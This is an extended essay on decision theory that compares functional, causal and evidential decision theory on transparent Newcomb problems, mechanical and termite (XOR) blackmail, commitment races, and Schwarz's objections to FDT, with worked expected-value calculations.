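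The calculation also supports a complaint in Schwarz's referee report. When FDT evaluates two-boxing, it gives 99% probability to cases in which Fiona never sees a full box, and in those cases the output being evaluated doesn't control what her body does. FDT can therefore evaluate an act mainly by situations in which the agent does not perform it. Schwarz takes this as proof that FDT cannot be a theory about what would happen if the agent performed the act, because "if she did A, she would do A" is trivially true. Fiona can accept this conclusion, as she could in the ordinary problem.

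### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that they leave out of their calculations for simplicity. In this version, Fiona chooses a whole policy, such as "one box if box B is full, both if it is empty", rather than an output for a single observation. She then takes the action the policy assigns to what she sees. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

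Suppose two copies of Fiona are in rooms marked 1 and 2, and they are paid only if they press different buttons. If she sets one output at a time, each copy has to guess what her function returns for the other room's number. If she chooses a policy, she can settle on "left in room 1, right in room 2", and both copies will follow it.

A stricter predictor can cause the same trouble for a single chooser. Suppose the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind whatever the agent sees, and she is right 99% of the time about whether the agent has that policy. If Fiona expects to take both boxes when box B is empty, she lacks that policy, so her output for "full" cannot improve her chances of finding box B full. Her expected payoff is $11,000 if she takes both boxes when box B is full and $10,990 if she takes only box B, so she takes both. Given that choice, taking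 both is also best when box B is empty. Yet the policy of always leaving box A has an expected payoff of $990,000. Fiona finds it if she compares policies, but she can miss it if she sets one output at a time. So the difference between these methods can matter with only one chooser, unless we count the predictor as a second agent.

### Three arguments for leaving the $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that leaving $1,000 in plain view looks strange. They defend it with three arguments, based on precommitment, the value of information and utility.

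If Carl and Eve heard about the transparent boxes in advance, both would bind themselves to leave box A behind. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and may cost money, but Fiona would leave box A behind without advance warning or any means of binding herself. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because it advises an agent to stop following it in future problems of this kind but keep following it in those already under way. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

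The argument from the value of information starts from a standard principle in economics, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Eve violates this principle. If she wears a blindfold and the predictor knows it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and averages $990,000. If she sees what is in the boxes, she averages $11,000, so she should pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. This counts against EDT, but the argument doesn't work against Carl, who takes both boxes with or without a blindfold and would pay nothing for one.

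Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from utility gives the other two arguments their force. People who follow FDT nearly always find a full box, while people who follow CDT or EDT nearly always find an empty one. Anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They think it would be odd if we had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good.

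### A good disposition and a foolish act

A two-boxer can agree that it pays to be disposed to leave box A behind, but still deny that leaving it is right once she can see the million.

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* defends this distinction with a story adapted from Parfit. Tom is obviously someone who carries out his threats no matter what happens to him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him, just as obviously, someone who ignores threats no matter what happens to him. Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch causes Tom to threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat and the bomb goes off. Chappell thinks Joe was sensible to take the pill but disastrously foolish to ignore this threat.

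Parfit had aimed his story at Gauthier, who judged choices by whether they came from a beneficial disposition. Chappell uses it against Yudkowsky, who had written that a rational agent never envies someone else's mere choices. Yudkowsky's example was Rachel, a two-boxer who envies the one-boxer Irene. According to Chappell, Rachel would like to have had Irene's disposition while the predictor was filling the boxes, and then to surprise everyone by taking both, so she does not envy Irene's choice.

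One reply under *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* is that nobody can have this combination. To take both boxes, an agent would need an instruction to do so in her source code, and a predictor who had read the code would have found it. That is correct if the predictor is infallible. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred finds box B full and leaves with $1,001,000. Another commenter suggests that Joe should have been disposed to ignore all threats except those that obviously came from a glitch, since giving in to those would not encourage more. This would have saved Joe, but only because Tom's glitch was obvious.

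The disagreement is over the step from binding oneself to acting as if one were bound. Schwarz is willing to grant that an ideally rational agent who knew about Newcomb's problem in advance would bind herself to take one box. But binding, in his sense, turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so she ends up with one box without having decided to take it. Binding also happens early enough to affect the prediction, while her later choice does not. It can therefore be rational to arrange in advance to leave box A behind even if it is not rational to choose to leave it, and the precommitment argument gives no independent reason to think otherwise.

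Schwarz points out that whether Carl or Fiona gets more utility depends on how we compare them. If they stand in front of the same full box, Carl leaves with $1,000 more. If we follow them both from before the prediction, Fiona averages $990,010 and Carl $11,000. Neither side disputes these figures. Schwarz thinks the long-run comparison answers the question of which rule an engineer should build into an agent to make it do well over its lifetime. But even the engineer could instead keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A hitchhiker who minds cheating the driver more than losing $1,000 will pay under CDT too.

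Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what each act will yield should take the act that yields most, which rules out leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the principle, so it does not settle the matter either.

One-boxers do not always end up richer. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge, so two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair, because the demon punishes an agent for what she would do in a different problem. Schwarz replies that both demons reward a disposition. The cases do differ, because in Newcomb's original problem the predictor forecasts the same choice that the agent is now making. But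 the difference is less clear with transparent boxes, where an agent who finds box B empty misses out on the million because of what she would have done if it had been full.

The two camps may be answering different questions, and the forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives this as the reason the dispute persists. It quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the dispute is a semantic disagreement about what the project of decision theory is. Some of it surely is semantic, since Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses. But an agent must still decide whether to take box A, and redefining "rational" does not settle that choice.

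### Resolute choice and other relatives

Philosophers had proposed several theories that lead to the same act. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if she would later reject it on a fresh calculation. A hitchhiker who resolved in the desert to pay will therefore choose to pay in the city. But the theory requires an earlier plan, and someone who first hears of the transparent boxes when she is already looking at them doesn't have one. Fiona leaves the $1,000 anyway, because she asks what she would have planned.

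In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. He uses "reflexive decision models", in which the agent represents how her own beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. He also applies them to the toxin puzzle, where a rich man offers a prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The man pays the prize before it is time to drink, so the agent is in much the same position as a hitchhiker who has reached the city.

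Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* is even closer to FDT, and Schwarz complained in his report that Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned it. Fisher repairs Gauthier's theory, in which an agent evaluates the disposition to choose an act, not just the act. He concedes that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer his theory to CDT, but argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality.

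Fisher and Fiona can disagree about old predictions. Fisher evaluates dispositions from a "critical point" in time. If the predictor based her forecast on evidence she collected before the agent was born, Fisher leaves the forecast out of his evaluation unless he moves the critical point back that far. Fiona doesn't need a starting date, because the output of a mathematical function is the same whenever anyone computes it.

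Her theory is harder to apply for the same reason. An agent could have had a different disposition, so imagining that she did involves no contradiction. Schwarz asks why FDT could not use such a supposition, for example "I am the sort of agent who takes one box here". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They reject it because she would also have to imagine that every predictor of her real function forecasts the new one instead, which raises the original difficulty again. Their objection seems too hasty when the predictor examines the agent in the ordinary way, since the examination would have had a different result if the agent had been different. It is more convincing for a twin on the far side of the universe, whom no change in the agent's disposition could have affected.

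## Mechanical blackmail: when FDT refuses and when it pays

The hitchhiker benefits from being willing to pay $1,000, because the driver rescues only people she expects to pay. The same willingness is a disadvantage with blackmailers, who also look for people who will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call their example of this mechanical blackmail.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a computer program that would publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once started, the program sends the agent a letter and stops only if the agent wires the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on hearing of it. Her predictions are perfect. The agent has now received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

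The program makes the threat believable because the blackmailer cannot stop it once it is running. A victim might refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer, hoping she would lose her nerve at the deadline because publication would ruin her too.

Mechanical blackmail adapts a case by Soares and Fallenstein in which the agent is an AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has obtained its source code can release a virus that will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the system sends $100 million within a day. The demand is a thousandth of the damage in mechanical blackmail, compared with two-thirds of the minimum loss in the earlier case, so refusing is much riskier if the blackmailer can make mistakes.

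### Why Carl and Eve pay

Carl and Eve condition on the letter, so they compare only scenarios in which the program is already running. Carl's values are

E(V | do(ACT = pay), OBS = letter) = −$1,000

E(V | do(ACT = refuse), OBS = letter) = −$1,000,000

Eve gets the same values by conditioning on her act, because she already knows from the letter that the program is running and her act gives her no new information. She and Carl both pay. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she knows she can safely run the program on them. (In XOR blackmail, where the letter is worded differently, Eve's act does give her new information, and she and Carl disagree.)

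As with the transparent boxes, both would bind themselves in advance if they could, and here doing so would be worth up to $1,000 to each.

CDT does not always favour such binding, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a variant called Retro Blackmail. The researcher first obtains the trading system's original source code. The system then has a chance to rewrite itself to refuse payment. The researcher uses the old code to predict whether it will do so, and releases the virus only if the system looks sure to pay. Under CDT, the system assumes it cannot influence this prediction, because the prediction is based on a copy of its code. If it is certain that the copy would decline the rewrite, it expects the virus to come whatever it does. Rewriting itself would then increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid the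 rewrite.

An agent needs two changes to CDT to escape both kinds of blackmail, and Fiona's formula includes both. An agent that chooses a policy before taking its observations into account will refuse in the original case, even if it still judges policies by their causal effects. But it will pay in Retro Blackmail unless it also supposes that the forecast would change along with its algorithm's output.

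### Fiona's two hypotheticals

In Fiona's graph, her output for the input "letter" affects her losses in two ways. It determines what she does if the letter comes, and through the prediction it determines whether the letter comes at all:

output for "letter" → prediction → program runs or not → loss

As with the transparent boxes, she does not hold the letter fixed while she compares her options.

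If Fiona sets her output for "letter" to "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and runs the program, and Fiona loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", the blackmailer foresees the refusal and does not run the program, which would have cost Fiona $1,000,000. Fiona loses nothing this way, so she refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that Fiona would not want to switch to CDT even after receiving the letter. To consider switching, she would have to imagine that her algorithm switches to CDT when threatened, and such an algorithm would attract blackmailers.

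But if the blackmailer is infallible, Fiona never receives the letter, because she would refuse to pay. The question the case poses, what to do on receiving it, therefore never arises for her, and she loses nothing by refusing unless the blackmailer can make mistakes.

### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Let e be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment when the agent would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she makes no mistakes in the other direction, so she always threatens an agent who would pay. Fiona's expected values are then

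paying: −$1,000

refusing: −$1,000,000 × e

Refusing is better when e is below 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. In general, Fiona refuses when e is smaller than the demand divided by the damage.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples. In the first, the chance of error, e, is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average and Fiona refuses. In the second, they say that e is 0.011% and that Fiona pays. This must be a mistake, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average and she would have more reason to refuse than before. They probably meant 0.11%, which gives an average loss of $1,100.

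| Chance e of threatening an agent who would refuse | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | What Fiona does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pays |

The bottom row has the error rate of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Fiona takes one box there even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, but she pays a blackmailer who correctly predicts 99% of refusers. She risks $1,000 for $1,000,000 when she takes one box, and those amounts are reversed when she refuses to pay. So under FDT, agents should sometimes give in to blackmail. The stock-market figures come closer to supporting a rule of never paying, since the trading system should refuse as long as e is below two-thirds.

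Below the threshold, Fiona refuses even when she holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Suppose 10,000 agents like Fiona and 10,000 like Carl each face a blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09%. Each Carl loses $1,000, or $10,000,000 in total. About nine of the Fionas receive the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9,000,000 in total. On average, a Fiona loses $100 less than a Carl, but the nine who receive the letter would each have lost $999,000 less by paying. Since the dollars stand for utilities, these totals already allow for how much worse a large loss is than many small ones.

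### A blackmailer who threatens everyone

Suppose the blackmailer runs the program on everyone she has information about, whatever she predicts. Fiona's graph then has no arrow from her output to the letter, since the letter comes whether her output is "pay" or "refuse". She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

The threshold formula gives the same answer, because e is 100% here, far above the 0.1% threshold. Fiona's decision no longer affects whether she is blackmailed, so she agrees with Carl and Eve.

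Mixed cases are harder. Suppose one blackmailer in 2,000 threatens everyone and the rest are perfect predictors. Refusing costs Fiona $500 on average, so she refuses. If a letter comes anyway, she can infer that this blackmailer is the one in 2,000, because a perfect predictor would have left her alone. She still refuses, even though she paid in the previous case while believing the same thing, that the blackmailer would have threatened her regardless.

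This is consistent because her belief has a different source in each case. When we tell Fiona that the blackmailer threatens everyone, that information does not depend on her decision. In the mixed case, she infers it from her own refusal. If her output were "pay", the perfect predictors would write to her too, and she could infer almost nothing from a letter about who had sent it. As in Newcomb's problem, she cannot use a belief that depends on her output as a reason to change that output.

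Fiona would pay if she had independent evidence that her blackmailer was indiscriminate. Suppose the letter came with proof that its sender had threatened everyone in town, and only an indiscriminate blackmailer could produce such proof. Fiona's function would then have a different input, "letter with proof". Its output for that input doesn't affect whether the perfect predictors write to her, so she can pay without encouraging them.

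### Committing first

If Fiona pays blackmailers who ignore predictions, it may seem that other blackmailers should ignore predictions too. A blackmailer could set her program to start on a timer she cannot switch off, and stop thinking about whether her victims will pay.

Whether this works on Fiona depends on why the blackmailer sets the timer. Suppose she sets it because she predicts that Fiona will pay a committed blackmailer. The commitment then depends on Fiona's output, just as the letter did in the original case. If Fiona's output for a letter from a committed blackmailer is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and doesn't set the timer. So Fiona refuses, as long as the blackmailer's predictions are good enough. But if the blackmailer sets the timer without considering how anyone will respond, the commitment doesn't depend on Fiona's output, so Fiona pays.

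A blackmailer can therefore get money from Fiona by committing herself blindly. But if her victim has blindly committed to refusing, both lose $1,000,000.

Kokotajlo (2019) describes this danger in general terms in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He argues that consequentialists will want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that the results can be disastrous when they commit too soon. By consequentialists he means agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether somebody's past malice created their current options. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputation. He worries that people may be entering such a race by building AI systems that can modify themselves, although he describes his claims as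 vaguely stated and weakly held.

Kokotajlo's description fits Carl, but it fits Fiona only partly, because she cares how the letter came about, at least when its arrival depended on her. But FDT does not by itself end the race. If two agents are each trying to settle on a policy that the other must accommodate, Fiona needs a graph that shows whose output depends on whose. Yudkowsky could not yet draw that kind of graph in 2009.

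There may be a cheaper deterrent than always refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares let Fiona choose only between paying and refusing, but suppose she could refuse at random, with probability r. A blackmailer who runs the program on her gains $1,000 if she pays and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so the blackmailer's expected gain is

(1 − r) × $1,000 − r × $1,000,000 = $1,000 − $1,001,000r

This is negative once r exceeds about 0.1%. If Fiona refuses 0.2% of the time, a blackmailer who runs the program on her can expect to lose $1,002. If someone with a timer threatens her anyway, Fiona loses about $3,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refused. The method fails against a blackmailer who can predict the random draw and would run the program only when Fiona was going to pay.

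### Threats and ordinary bargains

A baker also bakes because he predicts that people will pay. Fiona would go hungry if she refused everyone who acted on such a prediction, so she needs to tell threats from offers.

FDT does this without a separate definition of a threat. Fiona compares how she would fare if her output were "pay" or "refuse", and lets the other person's behaviour vary with their forecast of that output. If the baker expected her to refuse, she would get no bread. If the driver in the desert expected her to refuse, she would die there. But if a competent blackmailer expected her to refuse, she would keep her $1,000 and hear nothing more. So Fiona pays the baker and the driver, and refuses the blackmailer.

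The forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion relative to a default outcome, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. The victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must leave both worse off than the default, and if the victim resists, the extorter must prefer not to carry it out.

Mechanical blackmail nearly fits the definition of extortion. If the default is worth $0 to both, surrender gives the blackmailer $1,000 and costs the agent $1,000, and publication costs each of them $1,000,000. The blackmailer would also rather not publish, but can't stop the program once it is running. The driver's offer does not fit, because the hitchhiker is better off paying for the ride than she would be if the driver had never stopped. Each offer in a trade negotiation carries an implied threat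 to walk away, but we don't call it extortion because walking away usually just returns both sides to the default.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Once the letter has arrived and the program is running, both the blackmailer and the agent prefer payment to publication, just as a buyer and a seller both prefer a sale to no sale. Carl considers only this stage, so he sees a bargain that costs him $1,000 and saves him $1,000,000. To recognize it as a threat, he would have to consider what would have happened without it.

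This is easy when the default is obvious, but often it isn't. A landlord who says he will evict a tenant unless she pays a higher rent may be making a threat or quoting the market price, depending on what he would have done with a tenant he knew would refuse. Fiona doesn't have to settle which outcome is the default, but she still needs to know how the landlord's behavior depends on her output.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also lists three rough conditions under which extortion works well. The extorter should have a lot to gain compared with what she could lose, the victim should have little to gain by holding out compared with what he could lose, and the threat should hurt the victim much more than the extorter. Mechanical blackmail meets only the second condition, since the blackmailer risks $1,000,000 for $1,000 and publication hurts both equally. She needs to be more than 99.9% sure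 of payment to gain, on average, from running the program. A blackmailer with less to lose could act on much weaker forecasts, and Fiona is more likely to pay that kind of blackmailer.

### Donald, Stormy and one dollar

Schwarz discusses a version without a program. Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and is considering blackmail. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion also becomes public and both suffer. He would be better off paying, and Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If Donald were irrational enough to expose her at his own expense, and she knew it, she would leave him alone.

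Decision theorists usually take such cases to show that it can be better for an agent to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares say instead that refusing is rational. Schwarz tests this by reducing the demand to a single payment of $1 to protect a secret that would ruin you. He thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may seldom receive such demands, but you have already received one and can no longer choose to avoid it.

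He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who follows FDT could find herself in this position. He also says you are rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing will not discourage future blackmailers.

The case needs both clarifications. If error were impossible, a defender of FDT could say that the case never arises for anyone who follows the theory, as one reader of Schwarz's blog argued in January 2019. Without the certainty about the future, Carl might refuse too, since a reputation for refusing could be worth far more than the secret.

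In October 2022 another reader, James, correctly objected that FDT does not always recommend refusing to pay the dollar. If there is some chance that the blackmailer threatened you unconditionally, FDT recommends paying when the demand is small enough, and it can be used to calculate how small. With a secret worth $100,000, as in his example, and a demand of $1, Fiona refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz was also right when he replied that there is still a possible blackmailer, highly but not perfectly reliable, against whom FDT recommends keeping your dollar and being ruined.

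Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly sends a letter to one in every 200,000 people who would refuse to pay. Refusing then costs 50 cents on average, and paying costs $1. Out of 200,000 people who would refuse, about one loses $100,000 and each of the others saves $1. FDT favors refusing because the total loss is half of what 200,000 payers would lose. But the only refuser who ever has to act on this advice is the one who loses $100,000. Schwarz thinks the savings of people who never received a letter give that person no reason to refuse.

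Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection. He thinks refusing would be insane, Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational, and neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

### The victim who may not be real

The LessWrong user dxu tried to break this deadlock, and a reader copied the main passages into the comments on Schwarz's post in May 2020. According to dxu, the outcome of some problems depends on something that never happens. The blackmailer considers what you would do if you received a demand and sends none if you would refuse, so your hypothetical refusal protects you. One could tell the story from the point of view of that hypothetical person. dxu therefore thinks that a story in which "you" are being blackmailed leaves open whether you are the real victim or only a hypothetical one, and that your decision settles which. You are almost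 certainly real if you pay, and very likely a version of yourself in an extremely improbable or even inconsistent world if you refuse.

Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but he did not agree that it is relevant to rational choice, and he found no argument in the comment that it is.

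The argument is easiest to take literally if the blackmailer makes her prediction by running a detailed simulation, one that reads a simulated letter and wonders what to do. Soares and Fallenstein had written something similar, that an agent who refuses acts as if it cannot tell whether it is seeing the virus or is part of the blackmailer's prediction. But if the agent really can't tell, this is a reason that Carl can use as well. Let s be his probability that he is the simulation, and suppose he cares about the real Carl and expects him to pay if threatened. If he is the simulation, refusing saves the real Carl $1,000. If he is the real Carl, refusing costs him $999,000 more than paying. Refusing is therefore better only if

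s × $1,000 > (1 − s) × $999,000

which means that he must be more than 99.9% sure that he is the simulation. If he instead expects the real Carl to refuse, then paying as the simulation would bring a $1,000,000 loss on the real Carl, and he should refuse even if s is only 50%. So CDT can recommend refusing, depending on what Carl expects of himself, and his uncertainty about who he is does not favour FDT in particular.

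Many predictions, however, need no simulation. Stormy may predict Donald's response because she knows he is proud, or because she watched how he treated the last person who threatened him. She is then not simulating anyone reading a letter, so a man who is holding one can be sure that he is real. Without the simulation, dxu's argument only tells us to choose as if our decision also settled whether the letter came. That describes how Fiona reasons, but Schwarz already knew this and was asking why anyone should reason that way.

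### A causal decision theorist who values revenge

Schwarz grants that blackmail raises a real problem for selfish agents, but he would solve it by changing what they want. Suppose Donald is so proud that he would rather expose Stormy, and suffer for it himself, than submit. CDT then recommends exposing her, because doing so has the best consequences by his own values. Stormy can see that he is proud, so she leaves him alone. Schwarz says that such agents, like those who follow FDT, rarely face blackmail. If he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. He refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for more on how such motives could arise.

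James replied that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. If we may rewrite an agent's desires whenever her theory gives poor results, we can no longer use cases to compare theories. The reply is fair if the question is what an agent should do given what she already wants. A selfish Donald who has received the demand gets no help from learning that a prouder man would have avoided it. Schwarz does not claim otherwise, since he still thinks a selfish Donald should pay.

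As a way of building agents, the proposal has a clear advantage over FDT. A vengeful agent needs only ordinary causal reasoning and a strong dislike of giving in. She doesn't need a graph showing what would have happened if a mathematical function had returned something else. Her refusal also isn't strange, because it gets her what she most wants at that moment.

But the desire for revenge has to be very strong. In mechanical blackmail, suppose that ruining the blackmailer is worth W to Carl. He refuses only if

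−$1,000,000 + W > −$1,000

so W must exceed $999,000. A blackmailer who knows that W is $1,500,000 can still get her $1,000 by threatening damage of $2,000,000. Fiona responds to the larger threat by lowering the error rate she will tolerate from 0.1% to 0.05%, and she goes on refusing blackmailers who predict well enough.

Carl also wants revenge on every blackmailer. If W is $1,500,000, he refuses one who threatens everyone, and loses $1,000,000 that Fiona would have saved by paying $1,000. He may not regret this, since revenge was worth more to him than the money, but an engineer who gave him the desire for revenge in order to protect his wealth would. She could make him want revenge only on people who threatened him because they expected him to pay. He would then have to work out whether the letter would still have come if the blackmailer had expected him to refuse. When the blackmailer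 judges him by his temper or his record, this is an ordinary question about causes, which he can answer.

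## The termite letter: blackmail by selected news

Unlike the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail, who can ruin her victim, the sender of the letter in XOR blackmail can do no damage, but Eve pays her anyway.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor, who is greedy but famously honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. The letter states that she has sent it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or the house has termites and the homeowner will refuse. The predictor foresees perfectly what the homeowner would do on reading this, and posts the letter only if the statement is true. (XOR is the programmer's term for "one or the other but not both".)

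| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. Before any letter arrives, someone who would pay can expect to lose

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

and someone who would refuse can expect to lose

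0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

Both have the same 1% chance of termites, so the payer gets nothing for her extra $990.

Soares and Fallenstein devised the problem with larger sums and called it Evidential Blackmail. Their trading system assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. The expected loss is $100.2 million for a system that would pay and $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

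### Why Eve pays

Eve has the letter in her hand and conditions on it. If she also supposes that she pays, the letter can be true only if she has no termites. If she supposes that she refuses, it can be true only if she has them:

E(V | ACT = pay, OBS = letter) = −$1,000

E(V | ACT = refuse, OBS = letter) = −$1,000,000

So she pays. In mechanical blackmail, she already knew from the letter that the program was running, and she learned nothing more from her own act. After reading the termite letter, she still doesn't know whether she has termites, but she can tell from whether she pays.

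The predictor can make a lot of money from homeowners like Eve. If 100 out of 10,000 such homeowners have termites, the predictor writes to the other 9,900 and collects $9,900,000, while the 100 with termites hear nothing. If the homeowners are all like Fiona, the predictor can truthfully write only to the 100 with termites, and none of them pays. The LessWrong wiki entry *Termite dilemma* suggests that the predictor might still write to them to stay credible with people like Eve, which would give them a free warning about their termites.

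Eve's mistake, if it is one, does not require a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Of 10,000 people who would refuse to pay, 99 with termites get the letter, and 99 without termites get it by mistake. A refuser who gets the letter therefore has a 50% chance of termites. Of 10,000 people who would pay, 9,801 without termites get the letter and only one with termites does. Eve still much prefers the news that comes with paying. Nate Soares, answering an anonymous reader in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), thinks even 51% accuracy would probably be enough if termites cost enough compared with the payment. With the figures used here, 51% is slightly too low, because paying lowers Eve's expected loss from termites by about $790, less than the $1,000 payment. At 52%, paying lowers it by about $1,590, so she pays.

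### Two reasons for refusing

Carl refuses because the termites lie upstream of his act. Let t be the probability he gives to termites once he has read the letter. When he intervenes on his act, t stays the same, so paying is worth −$1,000,000t − $1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000t. He saves $1,000 by refusing, whatever t is. (If he knows that he will refuse, t is 1.)

Fiona sets her output for the input "letter". In her graph this output affects the prediction, and the prediction helps determine whether the letter comes:

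output for "letter" → prediction → letter ← termites

No arrow runs from her output to the termites. As before, she doesn't hold the letter fixed while she compares her options, so her expected values are still −$10,990 for paying and −$10,000 for refusing.

Fiona's margin is $990 and Carl's is $1,000 because they disagree about how much a payer with termites loses. Carl puts the loss at $1,001,000. Fiona puts it at $1,000,000, because in her hypothetical a payer with termites never gets the letter. Soares and Levinstein mistakenly have an FDT agent use Carl's figure when she considers having termites and paying. The mistake does not change her decision, and Soares gives the correct version in his reply to the anonymous reader.

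Suppose that Carl and Fiona have both received the letter, refused to pay, and found termites. Yudkowsky and Soares consider how each would answer if asked what would have happened had they paid. Carl answers that the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and he would have lost another $1,000. His answer implies that an infallible, honest predictor would have made a mistake and sent a false letter. Fiona answers that the predictor would have foreseen her paying and would not have written. Yudkowsky and Soares think Carl's answer hints at why CDT goes wrong elsewhere. It does him no harm here, because he and Fiona agree that the termites would have been there anyway.

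In mechanical blackmail, whether the program ran depended on Fiona's output, so being someone who refuses kept the blackmailer from starting it. Her refusal in the termite case only changes the circumstances in which she gets a letter. Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail" for this reason, and in the wiki's version the predictor adds that she did not put the termites there herself. If the predictor did put termites in the house of everyone she expected to refuse, Fiona's graph would need an arrow from Fiona's output to the termites, and Fiona would pay.

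Refusing is also easier to defend here than in mechanical blackmail. If Fiona refuses a mechanical blackmailer who wrongly predicted she would pay, she loses $999,000 more than if she had paid. Refusing the termite letter saves her $1,000, and paying would not have removed the termites.

Soares's correspondent accepted that the best plan beforehand is never to pay, but still thought that the best plan once the letter has come is to pay, because anyone who pays after getting the letter must be free of termites. Soares disagrees. He says that paying has no effect on termites, so someone who pays wastes $1,000 whatever she has learned. The homeowner is choosing between two pairs of possibilities, not between a letter with termites and a letter without them. If she would refuse, she gets a letter if she has termites and no letter if she doesn't. If she would pay, she gets a letter if she doesn't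 have termites and no letter if she does. The chance of termites is the same in both pairs.

He adds that Fiona should reason as if she might be holding the letter in a house without termites, a situation her refusal will make impossible. The predictor has to imagine that situation before deciding whether to write. If the predictor sees that Fiona would refuse, the predictor can't honestly send the letter, so the situation never arises.

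None of this would change Eve's mind. She agrees that paying has no effect on termites. She thinks she should choose the act that goes with the best prospects, and given the letter, that act is paying.

### The tickle defence and ratification

Evidential decision theorists have long had ways to stop Eve from choosing an act merely because it would be good news. King Solomon, for example, can escape his difficulty if he knows his own desires. The philosopher Ellery Eells turned this into a general defence of EDT. If a hidden cause can influence an act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and she can feel their pull (the "tickle") before she acts, then the act gives her no further evidence of the cause, and she can ignore the correlation.

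The second repair is Richard Jeffrey's ratification. The agent supposes she has settled on an option and asks whether, given that supposition, going through with it would still be better than switching at the last moment. She should choose only an option that passes this test.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that neither repair helps Eve with the termite letter, because she pays even if she knows herself perfectly, and even if she knows she will pay. Soares and Levinstein give this as one reason to prefer the case to the smoking lesion, the standard counterexample to EDT, in which the agent must be unsure of her own desires.

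With an infallible predictor, the claim holds. Suppose Eve has settled on paying and is nearly sure that she has no termites. If she refused, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the letter would mean that she has termites, so paying passes the test. Refusing fails it because, if she had settled on refusing, switching to paying would bring the good news that she has no termites. This is true however well Eve knows herself, as long as she gives both acts some probability. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she will refuse only if she is made certain that she won't pay, which removes paying from the comparison. They agree with the philosopher James Joyce that a theory that has to be given the right answer in advance cannot be correct.

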